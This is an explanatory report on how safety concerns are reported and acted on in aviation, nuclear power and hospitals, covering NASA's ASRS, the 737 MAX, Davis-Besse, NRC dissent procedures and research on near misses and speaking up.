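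Airlines collect reports through the Aviation Safety Action Program. Each airline sets up its own version by agreement with the FAA and, where there is one, the union. A committee with one member from each party reviews the reports. FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) requires consensus, meaning that every member can accept the decision, even if it is no one's first choice. If the members cannot agree about an apparent violation, the FAA's member decides whether to accept the report.

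| | NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System | An airline's Aviation Safety Action Program |
|---|---|---|
| Who may know the reporter's name | NASA's analysts, until they remove it | The programme's manager and the committee, which can choose to work without names |
| Protection | The FAA waives a fine or suspension under the four conditions | The FAA takes no action against the author of an accepted report, and the airline cannot use the report for discipline |
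| Deadline | 10 days, to qualify for the waiver | No fixed limit, though the committee may consider lateness if the FAA has other evidence |
| Main exclusions | Crimes, accidents, incompetence and deliberate violations | Crimes, drugs, alcohol, falsification, and reckless or intentional conduct |
| Power to correct a hazard | None | The committee recommends, and the airline decides |

The committee is much closer than NASA to people who can fix a problem, but it has more power over pilots than over the airline. It can require a pilot to retrain, because a pilot who does not complete the training loses the programme's protection. If the airline's procedures are at fault, the airline may adopt, change or decline the committee's recommendation. It must record its reason for declining, which at least leaves evidence that someone in authority considered the matter.

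### What the number of reports can measure

NASA's system received about 400 reports a month at first. It took in 11,992 in June 2026 alone, according to NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026), and has received more than 2.3 million in total. It is tempting to treat such figures as a measure of danger, or of trust, but they mix the two:

R = N × r

The number of reports (R) is the number of events worth reporting (N) multiplied by the share of those events that people report (r). Suppose an airline received 200 reports last year, when 1,000 events occurred and staff reported 20% of them. This year it receives 300. Staff may have become more open and reported 30% of 1,000 events, or they may still have reported only 20%, but of 1,500 events.

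The number of reports also varies with air traffic. It fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, which NASA (2021) attributed to the reduction in flying during the pandemic. The choice of reporting channels also affects the number. Air traffic controllers used to send about 1% of NASA's reports. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*, their share jumped to about 10% in 2010 and 2011, after controllers got their own programme, which sent copies to NASA.

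People tend to read both rises and falls in the number of safety reports as good news. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* quotes NASA's view that the surge in 2023 was a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture". NASA was comparing 2023 with 2020, but the 2023 total of 106,087 was slightly below that of 2019. Charter operators filed fewer reports under the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) in 2025. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* treats this fall as an encouraging sign that safety measures are working, though the foundation planned to check whether its members were simply tired of reporting.

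Separating the number of events (N) from the share reported (r) requires another count of the same events. If recorders on aircraft show 1,000 departures from an assigned altitude and crews reported 300 of them, r is 30%. This works only for some hazards, because no instrument records how often a checklist confuses someone. The content of reports is often more useful than their number. If three pilots separately report misreading the same sign, the airport knows which sign to check.

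### From an alert to a repair

In 2023 NASA sent an alert about taxiway markings at Los Angeles International Airport. The airport replied that the area met the required standards, but agreed that a painted X could be hard to see in bad weather. It promised to repaint and enlarge the X, and to move it closer to the runway edge so that pilots would not mistake the area for an active one. After another alert that year, an FAA office promised to correct charts that gave conflicting directions for a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait. NASA says reports also contributed considerably to the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bans non-essential activity in the cockpit during critical phases of flight.

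Repainting an X is cheap and doesn't interfere with anyone's plans. NASA can't require the recipients of its alerts to act, and many don't reply. Connell counted 2,212 alerts from 2006 to 2015 and 939 responses. In 21% of the responses (about 200), the recipient had acted because of the alert. Another 11% had started to act but not finished, 15% had begun before the alert arrived, and 22% disputed the facts. Some recipients who never replied may have fixed the problem anyway, so these figures probably understate the effect.

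A hazard that is expensive to correct can keep appearing in reports for years. In its August 2026 newsletter, NASA published a controller's account of a jet approaching Teterboro airport, near New York, on a collision course with a small aircraft that was not talking to controllers. The controller begged for a review of the approach and wrote, "Controllers have been screaming about this for years." The frustration comes from reporting a hazard repeatedly without getting a decision. NASA does not verify such accounts, so this is one person's view of the risk.

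The worst recent example is the collision of an army helicopter and an airliner near Reagan National Airport in Washington on 29 January 2025, which killed 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents, attributed the collision partly to a helicopter route that passed directly beneath the path of landing airliners (*Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, 2026). The FAA had data showing repeated close encounters there and had not acted on recommendations from local controllers and helicopter operators.

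An NTSB official explained at the board's final meeting how the FAA had missed the pattern. According to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*, several reporting systems had captured thousands of close encounters, but the FAA mostly reviewed them one at a time to see whether anyone had broken a rule. Managers had made a similar mistake with Challenger's seal damage. The official also said that staff feared retaliation and that managers often discouraged reports because they "made the facility look bad". The records therefore probably understated the danger, but the FAA still had far more of them than it needed to recognize it.

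### Warnings about the 737 MAX

Some Boeing staff questioned the 737 MAX before two of the planes crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people. In both, a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and a new automatic system, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, repeatedly pushed the nose down.

The US House transportation committee's final report on the aircraft, published in September 2020, described a 2012 simulator test in which the system activated by mistake. A Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing continued to assume that pilots would react within about four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who knew about the test were authorised to check the company's work on the FAA's behalf, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the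 FAA.

In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked by e-mail whether the aircraft was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing kept the single-sensor design. Engineers ask many such questions while developing an aircraft, although this one looks like a prediction in hindsight. The e-mail was not an objection to the design and, like the requests for pictures of Columbia's wing, it did not require anyone senior to make a decision.

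In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory near Seattle, wrote to the head of the 737 programme that exhausted staff and late parts were endangering quality, and recommended shutting down the production line. He said he was hesitant to put his own family on a Boeing aircraft. The two men met, but production continued and Pierson retired that summer. After the first crash he wrote to the chief executive and then to the board.

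It is less clear whether Pierson had identified a cause of the crashes. Boeing denied any connection. Indonesian investigators traced the faulty sensor in the first crash to a repair shop, not the factory. Ethiopian investigators blamed the second crash on electrical faults dating from production, but the NTSB thought a bird had probably hit the sensor. Pierson's concern still deserved a better hearing than it got, since he was describing conditions that make mistakes of any kind more likely.

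A third concern surfaced only after both crashes, when Curtis Ewbank, an engineer who had worked on the MAX's cockpit systems, filed an internal ethics complaint in 2019. He said managers had earlier rejected a system for cross-checking airspeed because of its cost and the pilot training it might require. Nobody can be sure the system would have prevented either crash.

The production manager and the engineers took their concerns to people who were also responsible for delivering the aircraft. The employees acting for the FAA were supposed to be a check on this, but Boeing paid them. In a 2016 company survey that the House committee obtained, 39% of them felt undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

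### Speak Up

Congress responded in 2020 with a law that, among other things, required an expert panel to review Boeing's safety culture. The panel reported in February 2024, after studying more than 4,000 pages of company documents and interviewing over 250 people. It found a disconnect on safety between senior managers and other staff.

Boeing encouraged staff to report concerns through an internal channel called Speak Up, but the panel found that employees were unsure which of the company's reporting systems to use and when. Many also doubted that the systems would protect them from retaliation. Boeing had reorganised the management of the employees who act for the FAA to make it harder to interfere with them. The panel thought this helped but still saw room for retaliation through decisions about pay and the order of layoffs.

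Seven weeks before the report came out, a panel covering an unused door blew off a 737 MAX in flight because workers at the factory had not refitted its bolts. Boeing later said that reports through Speak Up had risen by more than 500% in the first months of 2024. The formula above shows why this increase is hard to interpret. Staff may have trusted the channel more, or the accident may have made them look harder for defects and feel safer reporting them while the press and Congress were watching. Figures on how many reports led to a repair, how long that took and what happened to the reporters would be much more useful for judging Speak Up than the increase in reports.

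In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024, including hundreds of breaches of its quality system. It also alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague, who acted for the FAA, to sign off on a 737 MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule, even though the colleague had already determined that the aircraft did not meet the standards. The alleged pressure predates most of Boeing's reforms, so it is poor evidence about whether they have worked.

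The FAA has stronger powers than fines. After the door accident it limited MAX production to 38 a month, and it didn't raise the limit to 42 until October 2025. It also controls the certificate that each new aircraft needs before delivery. It took back the issuing of these certificates for the MAX in 2019, and in September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing some of them, in alternating weeks.

NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System but has no power to ground aircraft. In November 2018, between the two 737 MAX crashes, an American airline captain used the system to report that the MAX's flight manual was "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". The report went into the public database, and the MAX kept flying until the second crash. Grounding an aircraft because of one captain's opinion would have been unreasonable.

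NASA's method also suits pilots better than designers. Once NASA removes the name and the airline, thousands of pilots could have written a report about a confusing taxiway. If only six engineers know about a weakness in a new aircraft, their managers can probably guess who reported it from the description alone. NASA's analysts may also take five working days to screen a report, and an airline can take delivery of a new aircraft in less time. The employee who was told to sign for the 737 MAX needed the authority to refuse and a manager who would accept the refusal.

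## Nuclear power: Davis-Besse and the legal protection of people who raise concerns

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio were repairing a tube in the reactor's steel lid when the tube tipped sideways. Acid had eaten away the more than six inches of steel that should have held it upright. Only a stainless-steel lining about 3/8 of an inch thick, which was not designed for the job, still held in the reactor's pressurised water. The lining held, so this was a near miss. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, calls the incident the industry's most serious safety issue since the Three Mile Island accident.

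The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects US reactors, can order a plant to shut down. Its staff had drafted such an order for Davis-Besse the previous November, but the NRC never issued it.

### Rust in the boric acid

Sixty-nine tubes, called nozzles, pass through the reactor vessel's lid, or head, and most of them guide the rods that control the reactor. The cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction but corrodes carbon steel. When the water leaks, it flashes into steam and leaves boric acid crystals behind. Many engineers at Davis-Besse believed that dry crystals on a hot head were harmless. Tests simulating a leaking nozzle had shown, however, that wet acid could remove about 4 inches of steel a year, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* (2002). Clean crystals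 are white, and rust turns them red or brown.

Staff could reach the reactor vessel head only through small drainage holes. In 1990 they proposed cutting larger openings for inspection and cleaning. The plant's managers cancelled the plan in 1992, revived it in 1994 and then deferred it at least 11 times, mainly to save money.

In 1996 an engineer reported rust-coloured deposits of boric acid on the reactor vessel head. He noted that the camera could reach only 50–60% of the surface and he could not tell whether the acid came from joints above the head or from a cracked nozzle. His report stayed open for nearly three years. Staff then closed it, partly because they assumed dry acid would not corrode the head.

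The plant had already received a clear warning. In 1998 boric acid completely dissolved one nut on a valve and 93% of another. FirstEnergy, which by then operated the plant, gave some of its staff an hour's training that covered what red and brown deposits mean. In May 2001 a Davis-Besse engineer presented the lessons at an industry workshop and ended with the slide "May your boric acid always be white!"

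There were also growing signs of a leak in the air around the reactor. Workers cleaned acid off the air coolers 28 times while the plant was running. They normally changed the radiation monitors' filters once a month, but now sometimes had to change them daily. A laboratory found iron oxide on the filters, so fine that it had probably come from a very small steam leak. FirstEnergy installed extra air filters, moved the monitors' sampling points and asked the NRC to relax a rule that could force a shutdown when monitors were out of service. The NRC agreed in November 1999.

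During the refuelling shutdown of April 2000, people filming the reactor head were astonished by "mountains" of boric acid. An engineer got permission to wash it off with pressurised hot water. After one day, workers took the equipment away without consulting the engineer in charge. The head went back on the reactor on schedule, with acid still covering its centre. A manager told the NRC's task force that the schedule had influenced the decision to stop. The completed work order described the job as "performed without deviations", and a staff newsletter reported that the head had been successfully cleaned. FirstEnergy's quality auditors praised the cleaning after reading the paperwork, without looking at the head or the videotapes.

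Someone raised a concern about how much of the head had been cleaned. The concern met the criteria for the plant's ombudsman programme, but the ombudsman apparently never processed it. The NRC's senior inspector at the plant also learned of the deposits but did not tell his supervisor or follow up. In Bell (2004), *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry*, the NRC's Inspector General calls the agency's conduct during that shutdown "an institutional failure".

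The plant's records therefore contained plenty of evidence, though most described a condition and not the serious harm it could cause. FirstEnergy treated cleaning the head as routine decontamination, so leaving the job half-finished did not look like a safety decision. The engineers who might have connected the signs were also overstretched. The engineering staff had shrunk from 218 in 1991 to 123 in 2001, and three different engineers had been responsible for the reactor's cooling system since 1995.

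It is less certain that a thorough cleaning in 2000 would have uncovered a cavity. At 4 inches a year, acid would take about 20 months to eat through 6.63 inches of steel, and the next shutdown came 22 months after that cleaning, so the whole cavity could have formed in between. An analysis that FirstEnergy commissioned for an insurance dispute, described in an NRC account, concluded that the cavity could have formed in as little as a few weeks. FirstEnergy had money at stake in that conclusion, which contradicted its own earlier investigation. But a clean head would have let inspectors see whether a nozzle was leaking, whenever the cavity formed.

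### The order that nobody signed

In early 2001 the operator of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around some of the plant's nozzles. If such a crack went all the way round, pressure could eject the nozzle and the reactor could lose its cooling water. In August the NRC asked the 12 most susceptible plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or justify a later date. By late November only Davis-Besse had not reached an agreement with the NRC. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until the plant's next refuelling, on 30 March 2002.

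The NRC's Inspector General, an internal watchdog, described what followed in *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002). All six other reactors of the same make were known to have cracks. NRC staff concluded that Davis-Besse probably had them too and drafted an order to shut it down by the end of the year. The agency's lawyers had no objection, and the draft went to the commissioners on 21 November.

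Around 27 November, a senior NRC manager told FirstEnergy about the draft and asked what the company could offer instead. The next day FirstEnergy proposed to shut down on 16 February, run the reactor slightly cooler until then, keep backup systems available and train its staff. It said replacement fuel could not arrive sooner.

Between 12 and 16 NRC staff then met to discuss the offer and voted twice. They first voted on whether to accept the offer or issue the order, and three people voted for the order. They then voted on whether a nozzle ejection or other serious event was likely before 16 February, and everyone agreed that it was not.

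The second vote did not settle the question in the first. The draft order was based on the lack of "reasonable assurance" that the plant was safe, so FirstEnergy bore the burden of proof. The second vote was on whether staff expected an accident. An engineer could answer no and still think that the company had failed to show its reactor was safe.

The director of the NRC's reactor office asked the three whether they were comfortable with the outcome. They said they did not feel strongly enough to use either of the agency's formal disagreement procedures, and he let the plant run until February. NASA's formal dissent process similarly excludes disagreements that a person can accept.

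The commissioners' assistants had also asked why 5 January would be more dangerous than 31 December, and the staff had no good answer, because they had chosen the deadline for convenience. But the same objection could be made to any deadline. Suppose, for illustration, that a reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident each day. No day is noticeably more dangerous than the one before, but over the 47 days from 31 December to 16 February the risk adds up to nearly 0.5%.

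### The Inspector General against the Commission

The Inspector General concluded that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. He also thought that the NRC had informally begun to demand absolute proof of danger before closing a plant.

The commissioners rejected this unanimously. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, their chairman, Meserve (2003), replied that the staff had considered the company's costs only after satisfying themselves about safety, and that the August request had always allowed a later date if a plant could justify it. He added that the cracks turned out to be within the range the staff had predicted. He admitted that the staff should have documented their reasons sooner, as the NRC took a year to do so, and should have made sure that they and the company shared the same understanding of the promised safety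 measures. ENR, a construction trade magazine, reported that the Inspector General's office stood by its findings but said it had not concluded that staff sacrificed safety.

Meserve was right about the nozzles. FirstEnergy found 24 cracks in five of them, and only one ran around a nozzle. That crack was 1.18 inches long and did not go through the wall. But the staff had estimated the chance of only one kind of failure, and the cavity could have caused the same accident in another way. One NRC engineer said that corrosion of the head "was not on the radar screen". An inspection in December would probably have exposed both problems, since the February inspection led workers to the cavity. When engineers may have overlooked a hazard, requiring the operator to show that a reactor is safe gives more protection than asking whether a known failure is likely.

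The NRC also had false information. FirstEnergy had shown the agency a selection of still pictures of the head, but not the video of the deposits left after the cleaning. According to the Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006), the NRC said it would never have allowed the delay if it had known the condition of the head.

### Andrew Siemaszko

Andrew Siemaszko, a system engineer at the plant, was credited with raising a concern and also accused of helping to hide one. FirstEnergy fired him after the corrosion was discovered, saying he had failed to report it. His supporters included the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group. Mother Jones' *How We Almost Blew Ohio* (2008) reports that they pointed to documents showing he had repeatedly told his bosses the reactor head needed a thorough cleaning. He filed a whistleblower complaint against the company.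 In 2005 the NRC barred him from working at the plants it licenses.

In August 2008 a federal jury convicted him on three of five counts and cleared him on the other two, according to Claims Journal (2008). The Department of Justice said he had produced a table for the NRC with false information about the 1996 inspection, and about visual inspections that did not appear on the videotapes. FirstEnergy had also used the table in a risk calculation that it sent to the NRC. His lawyers said the company had made him a scapegoat for speaking out. AP's *Engineer Gets Probation for Ohio Nuke Plant Cover-Up* (2009) reports that the judge gave him three years' probation and a $4,500 fine. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2010.

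The two accounts are compatible, because Siemaszko could have pressed for a proper cleaning in 2000 and still have helped to mislead the NRC in the autumn of 2001. The jury ruled on what he told the regulator, so its verdict does not show that he invented his earlier concern, though that concern would not excuse a false table.

The Department of Justice's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying* reports that David Geisen, an engineering manager, received four months of home confinement, three years' probation and a $7,500 fine for similar offences. A jury acquitted Rodney Cook, a consultant. FirstEnergy paid $28 million. An engineer in Siemaszko's position could lose his job for refusing to support a misleading document, but he could be prosecuted if he helps to write it.

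### What the law offers

Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act forbids employers to dismiss or otherwise penalise a nuclear worker for raising a safety concern with the NRC or, explicitly since 1992, with the employer. A worker who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor and must show that raising the concern contributed to the punishment. The employer can then win only with clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. A successful worker can get the job back, with lost pay and damages. The Act does not protect anyone who deliberately causes a safety violation without the employer's direction.

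The NRC enforces a parallel rule, 10 CFR 50.7, against companies. It can fine them or act against their licences, but it cannot give a worker their job back.

These remedies address the retaliation but do not fix the hazard. To report the hazard, a worker can call an NRC hotline or speak to the inspectors stationed at each plant. A panel of NRC staff decides whether to inspect, investigate or ask the company to look into the allegation, and the agency normally writes to the worker with the result. It tries to conceal the worker's identity but cannot guarantee this.

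### Millstone

Staff at the Millstone plant in Connecticut had these legal protections but were afraid to use them. In the early 1990s George Galatis, an engineer there, realised that crews were routinely moving all of a reactor's hot fuel into the storage pool at once, contrary to the plant's licensing documents. He argued with managers at Northeast Utilities, the owner, and later went to the NRC, which had known of the practice for years. Time magazine put his story on its cover in March 1996. By the end of that month all three of Millstone's reactors were shut down.

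In May 1996 the NRC published a policy on the "safety-conscious work environment", where staff raise concerns without fear of retaliation. The policy sets expectations but is not itself enforceable. Inspectors check whether companies meet these expectations by interviewing workers and examining how each company handles concerns. If they find that people are afraid to speak, the NRC can send the company a public letter demanding an explanation and a plan. It sent one to the Tennessee Valley Authority in 2016 about control-room operators at its Watts Bar plant.

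The NRC went further at Millstone in October 1996, when it ordered Northeast Utilities to draw up a plan for handling employees' concerns and to pay for an independent team to monitor the results before any reactor restarted. One reactor restarted in 1998 and another in 1999, and the third never did. Every month of delay cost the company far more than compensating one engineer would have, so its managers had a strong reason to convince staff that speaking up was safe.

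### Dissent inside the regulator

Since Davis-Besse, the NRC has replaced the two procedures that the three dissenters on its staff declined to use. Under directives from the mid-2010s, staff can use a non-concurrence process to object to a document still in preparation, or file a differing professional opinion about a decision already made.

An employee who disagrees with a draft can refuse to concur and explain why in writing. The employee's supervisor comments, and the manager responsible for the document must answer the objections before signing it. The manager may still sign, but the objection stays on record, and the employee can ask for it to be published.

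A differing professional opinion takes longer and involves people from outside the dispute:

1. The employee submits a written statement of the disagreement and its possible consequences.
2. A senior manager appoints a panel, normally of three people who had no part in the decision. The employee proposes candidates for one of the seats.
3. The panel interviews the employee, reviews the evidence and reports to the senior manager, who decides.
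4. The employee can appeal, in most cases to the agency's executive director.
5. The NRC publishes a summary and, if the employee wishes, the case file after a review for sensitive material.

In 2013 Michael Peck, a former resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used this procedure to argue that the plant should not run until its owner had shown that it could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The panel disagreed with him, and the executive director rejected his appeal in 2014, but the public could read his argument and the NRC's answer. There was no such record of the vote on Davis-Besse. When the Inspector General asked about the meeting, NRC staff could not produce notes or a list of attendees.

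### Deterrence and compensation

The silent engineer in the earlier example expected to lose $20,000 from retaliation and to gain $2,500 from speaking. By this rough estimate, she would gain overall from speaking only if the law restored more than 87.5% of her expected loss, after allowing for legal costs, delay and the chance of losing the case. Few people could count on that, so preventing retaliation would work better than compensating for it.

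A ban on retaliation can deter managers as well as compensate workers, but only if managers expect the penalty to be large and likely. Northeast Utilities was subject to the same statute before and after 1996, but that year the NRC made the company's treatment of staff a condition of restarting the Millstone reactors. The effect of that order cannot be separated from the effects of the publicity, the new managers and the repairs, but Millstone is the better evidence that a regulator can change behaviour.

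Fear of dismissal explains little of what investigators documented about the period before the cavity at Davis-Besse was discovered. The plant's ombudsman apparently did not process a concern about the cleaning, managers reassembled the reactor on schedule, and three NRC staff accepted being outvoted. A ban on retaliation would not have prevented the 11 decisions to defer openings that would have let engineers see the reactor head.

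## Experiments on near misses and on speaking up

Everyone who investigated Challenger, Columbia and Davis-Besse already knew what had gone wrong, which makes it hard to judge how clear the danger looked beforehand, or whether anyone would have criticised the same managers if they had been luckier. An experimenter can avoid this problem by giving several groups of people the same decision and changing only the outcome.

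### One decision, three outcomes

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students, NASA employees and NASA contractors read about a project manager whose mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by chance. They rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the manager whose mission succeeded, and rated both significantly higher than the manager whose mission failed.

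Psychologists call this outcome bias, the mistake of judging a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker could have known. Only luck separated the failed mission from the near miss. The failure may reveal a flaw in the planning, which gives readers some reason to think less of the manager, but the near miss revealed a flaw too.

The NASA participants showed the bias despite their experience. However, they were rating a written case, without schedule pressure or the risk of offending colleagues.

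### Driving into a storm

In a second set of experiments, participants operated a simulated Mars rover. Dillon and Tinsley showed everyone data on failures, and one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. The student participants played for payoffs, which gave them a reason to take the choice seriously.

Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen described the result in a 2011 Harvard Business Review article. The forecast gave a 95% chance of a severe sandstorm, and such a storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the rover's wheels, so driving on carried a 38% risk of wrecking them. Only 13% of the people without near-miss information drove on, compared with about three-quarters of those who knew the rover had come through earlier storms.

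Some of that confidence could be reasonable, depending on what people are unsure about. Suppose they don't know whether a part breaks on 1% or 10% of flights and consider the two rates equally likely, but they know that half of all breakages destroy the spacecraft. They should put the chance of losing the next flight at 2.75%. Then the part breaks and the spacecraft survives. This had a 0.5% chance of happening at the lower rate and a 5% chance at the higher one, so the higher rate is now 10 times as likely as the lower one. The chance of losing the next flight has risen to about 4.6%.

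But if engineers already know how often the part breaks, and are unsure only whether the spacecraft can survive the break, a flight that survives one is some evidence that it can. The first erosion of the shuttle's O-rings was alarming because it was unexpected, but managers came to treat it as evidence that the shuttle could tolerate erosion. The rover's earlier drives are harder to classify. Participants who doubted the 40% figure could learn something from them, but those who accepted it had no reason to change their decision.

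Dillon and Tinsley examined whether participants were revising the odds in this way, and concluded that people with near-miss information felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of how likely failure was. They suggested that the feeling comes from association and the estimate from applying rules. If they are right, showing a manager the correct failure rate may achieve little, because the manager may already accept it and still feel safe.

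### "Almost happened"

The same near miss can also frighten people, depending on how they see it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur took fewer precautions the next time. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened counteracted this effect. The pattern held for decisions about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water drilling, and among people with different levels of real expertise.

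In one of Dillon's examples in *Close encounters*, trees that happen to stand in the right place save a house from a mudslide. The owner can conclude that the house is well protected, which Dillon calls the "resilient" reading, or that it would have been destroyed if the trees had grown a few metres further along, which she calls the "vulnerable" reading. Dillon thinks the vulnerable reading works by making the harm vivid, not by changing anyone's estimate of how likely a mudslide is. If she is right, it would help for engineers reporting a near miss to describe what would have happened next, as well as how often the fault occurs.

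People also differ in how they tend to interpret near misses. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* presents a ten-question scale of this tendency, developed with 298 people recruited online. The scale predicted how individuals responded to a near-miss scenario. According to an article from AIHA, an American association of occupational health professionals, safety specialists are almost the only people who routinely see near misses as warnings before an accident. If so, that is a reason to include them when managers review a near miss, although a scale tested on online volunteers cannot establish how safety specialists think.

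Nearly all of these results come from people making choices on paper or on a screen, and the effects may be smaller outside the laboratory. In 1996 many people in South Carolina left home to avoid Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that this needless evacuation played only a minor part in residents' decisions when Hurricane Fran approached later that year. This test differs slightly from the experiments, which mostly concern people who escaped harm without taking precautions.

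### Near misses in working organisations

In *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events*, Dillon, Madsen and their colleagues looked for similar effects in NASA's reports of anomalies during uncrewed missions. The reports cover 1989 to 2010, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014). Staff reported more near misses when NASA's leaders emphasised safety over goals such as efficiency, and when a project had higher stakes.

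Periods with a strong safety climate may have differed in other ways, and a count of reports cannot show whether people noticed more near misses or were more willing to report them. The researchers therefore also ran laboratory experiments, which confirmed that both influences made people more likely to tell a near miss from a success. In related studies, short messages about accountability, the importance of a project or aversion to risk made business students and NASA staff examine near misses more critically.

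Accountability can also discourage learning. Experiments with novice pilots on flight simulators and an analysis of pilots' reports to NASA supported the idea that pilots who answer to supervisors are less likely to ask what they themselves could have done better. A manager who demands an explanation may therefore get a good defence of what happened but learn little from it.

Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, used data from 1990 to 2007 to study whether US airlines became safer after near misses. They found that airlines improved after accidents, including those of other airlines, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after other near misses. Georgetown McDonough's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* explains that airlines learned when an event belonged to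 a recognised category that had already caused accidents, which excludes the unfamiliar hazards that most need early attention.

According to the university's account, no aircraft collided on the taxiways during a month of monitoring at four airports, but some came within three seconds of a possible collision.

| Airport | Near collisions | Aircraft interactions | Near collisions per 100,000 interactions |
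|---|---|---|---|
| John F. Kennedy, New York | 8 | 148,883 | 5.4 |
| Minneapolis–St Paul | 6 | 64,607 | 9.3 |
| Memphis | 5 | 16,433 | 30.4 |
| Atlanta | 21 | 253,360 | 8.3 |

The researchers ask whether Atlanta is in greater danger than Minneapolis or more skilled at moving aircraft close together. Georgetown McDonough reports that near collisions were 31% more frequent at Atlanta, but the counts in the same account give Atlanta a slightly lower rate per interaction. Memphis stands out, but on the basis of only five events. Even a correct rate would not show whether close spacing reflects skill or luck. That would require examining what stopped each pair of aircraft from colliding.

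### Better-led units, more errors

Near misses in hospitals led to an early discovery about reporting. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) begins with a bag of the wrong drug hanging beside a heart-surgery patient. A nurse noticed it more than 24 hours after the patient arrived on the unit, when at least six health professionals had already shared responsibility for the patient's care.

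Amy Edmondson expected that well-led hospital units would make fewer drug errors. She studied eight randomly chosen units in two teaching hospitals. Over six months, medical investigators looked for drug errors by checking charts, visiting the units every day and collecting confidential reports. Edmondson separately surveyed 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists, and 159 replied. The units' rates of detected errors ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days.

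Across the eight units, error rates were higher where staff rated the nurse manager's coaching more highly, with a correlation of 0.74 (1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly). Taken at face value, this meant that good leadership was bad for patients. The correlation became slightly stronger after allowing for severity of illness, so it could not be explained by better-led units treating sicker people.

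Edmondson's explanation was that the investigators were counting detected errors, and that staff in the better-led units were more willing to reveal them. In the earlier formula for aviation reports, leadership was raising r, the share reported. She had two further pieces of evidence:

- For errors known only from voluntary reports, the correlation with coaching was 0.79. For errors that also appeared in the chart review, which depends less on staff being candid, it was 0.31 and not statistically significant.
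- A second researcher, who had seen neither the survey nor the error counts, observed and interviewed staff in every unit. He ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes, and his ranking closely matched the error rates, with one unit clearly out of place.

In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said her manager made her feel "on trial". Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* reports that managers in the more open units often wore scrubs and discussed their own mistakes, while those in punitive units tended to wear business suits. These differences were between units of the same hospital, so an organisation-wide survey average could hide a frightened team.

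Edmondson's later work on psychological safety developed from this study. The study overturned the first interpretation of the data but did not prove the opposite one. With eight units, the difference between correlations of 0.79 and 0.31 could be due to chance. Her direct measure of willingness to report had a weaker correlation with errors, 0.55, which was not significant. The chart review also did not show that open units made fewer mistakes. Edmondson wrote that actual and detected errors cannot be separated in most real workplaces.

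Larger surveys that rely on incident reports have the same problem. One such survey linked questionnaires from 1,033 nurses in 78 units to six months of reported medication errors. Including many more units makes a chance result less likely but does not remove the problem.

### Fear, futility and the quick fix

Employees may stay silent because they expect to be ignored, as well as out of fear. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for a 2003 study, and 85% recalled feeling unable to raise an issue with someone above them. The most common reason, given by about 30%, was fear of being seen as negative or a troublemaker. A quarter thought that speaking up would make no difference, and slightly fewer feared punishment. The sample was small and the issues went well beyond safety, but the answers match the two terms in the silent engineer's calculation,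 her chance of being heard and her risk of retaliation. A promise of protection addresses the risk of retaliation but not the chance of being heard.

Anita Tucker found a third reason by observing 26 nurses at work in nine hospitals chosen for the quality of their nursing. Problems such as missing supplies or information interrupted each nurse about once an hour. The nurses used a quick fix, such as borrowing supplies from the next unit, for 93% of these failures and reported only 7% to someone who might remove the cause. Coping with failures took up 15% of their time. They were experienced and dedicated, but they had patients waiting and saw solving problems alone as part of being competent. Staff at Davis-Besse behaved in much the same way when they kept changing clogged filters.

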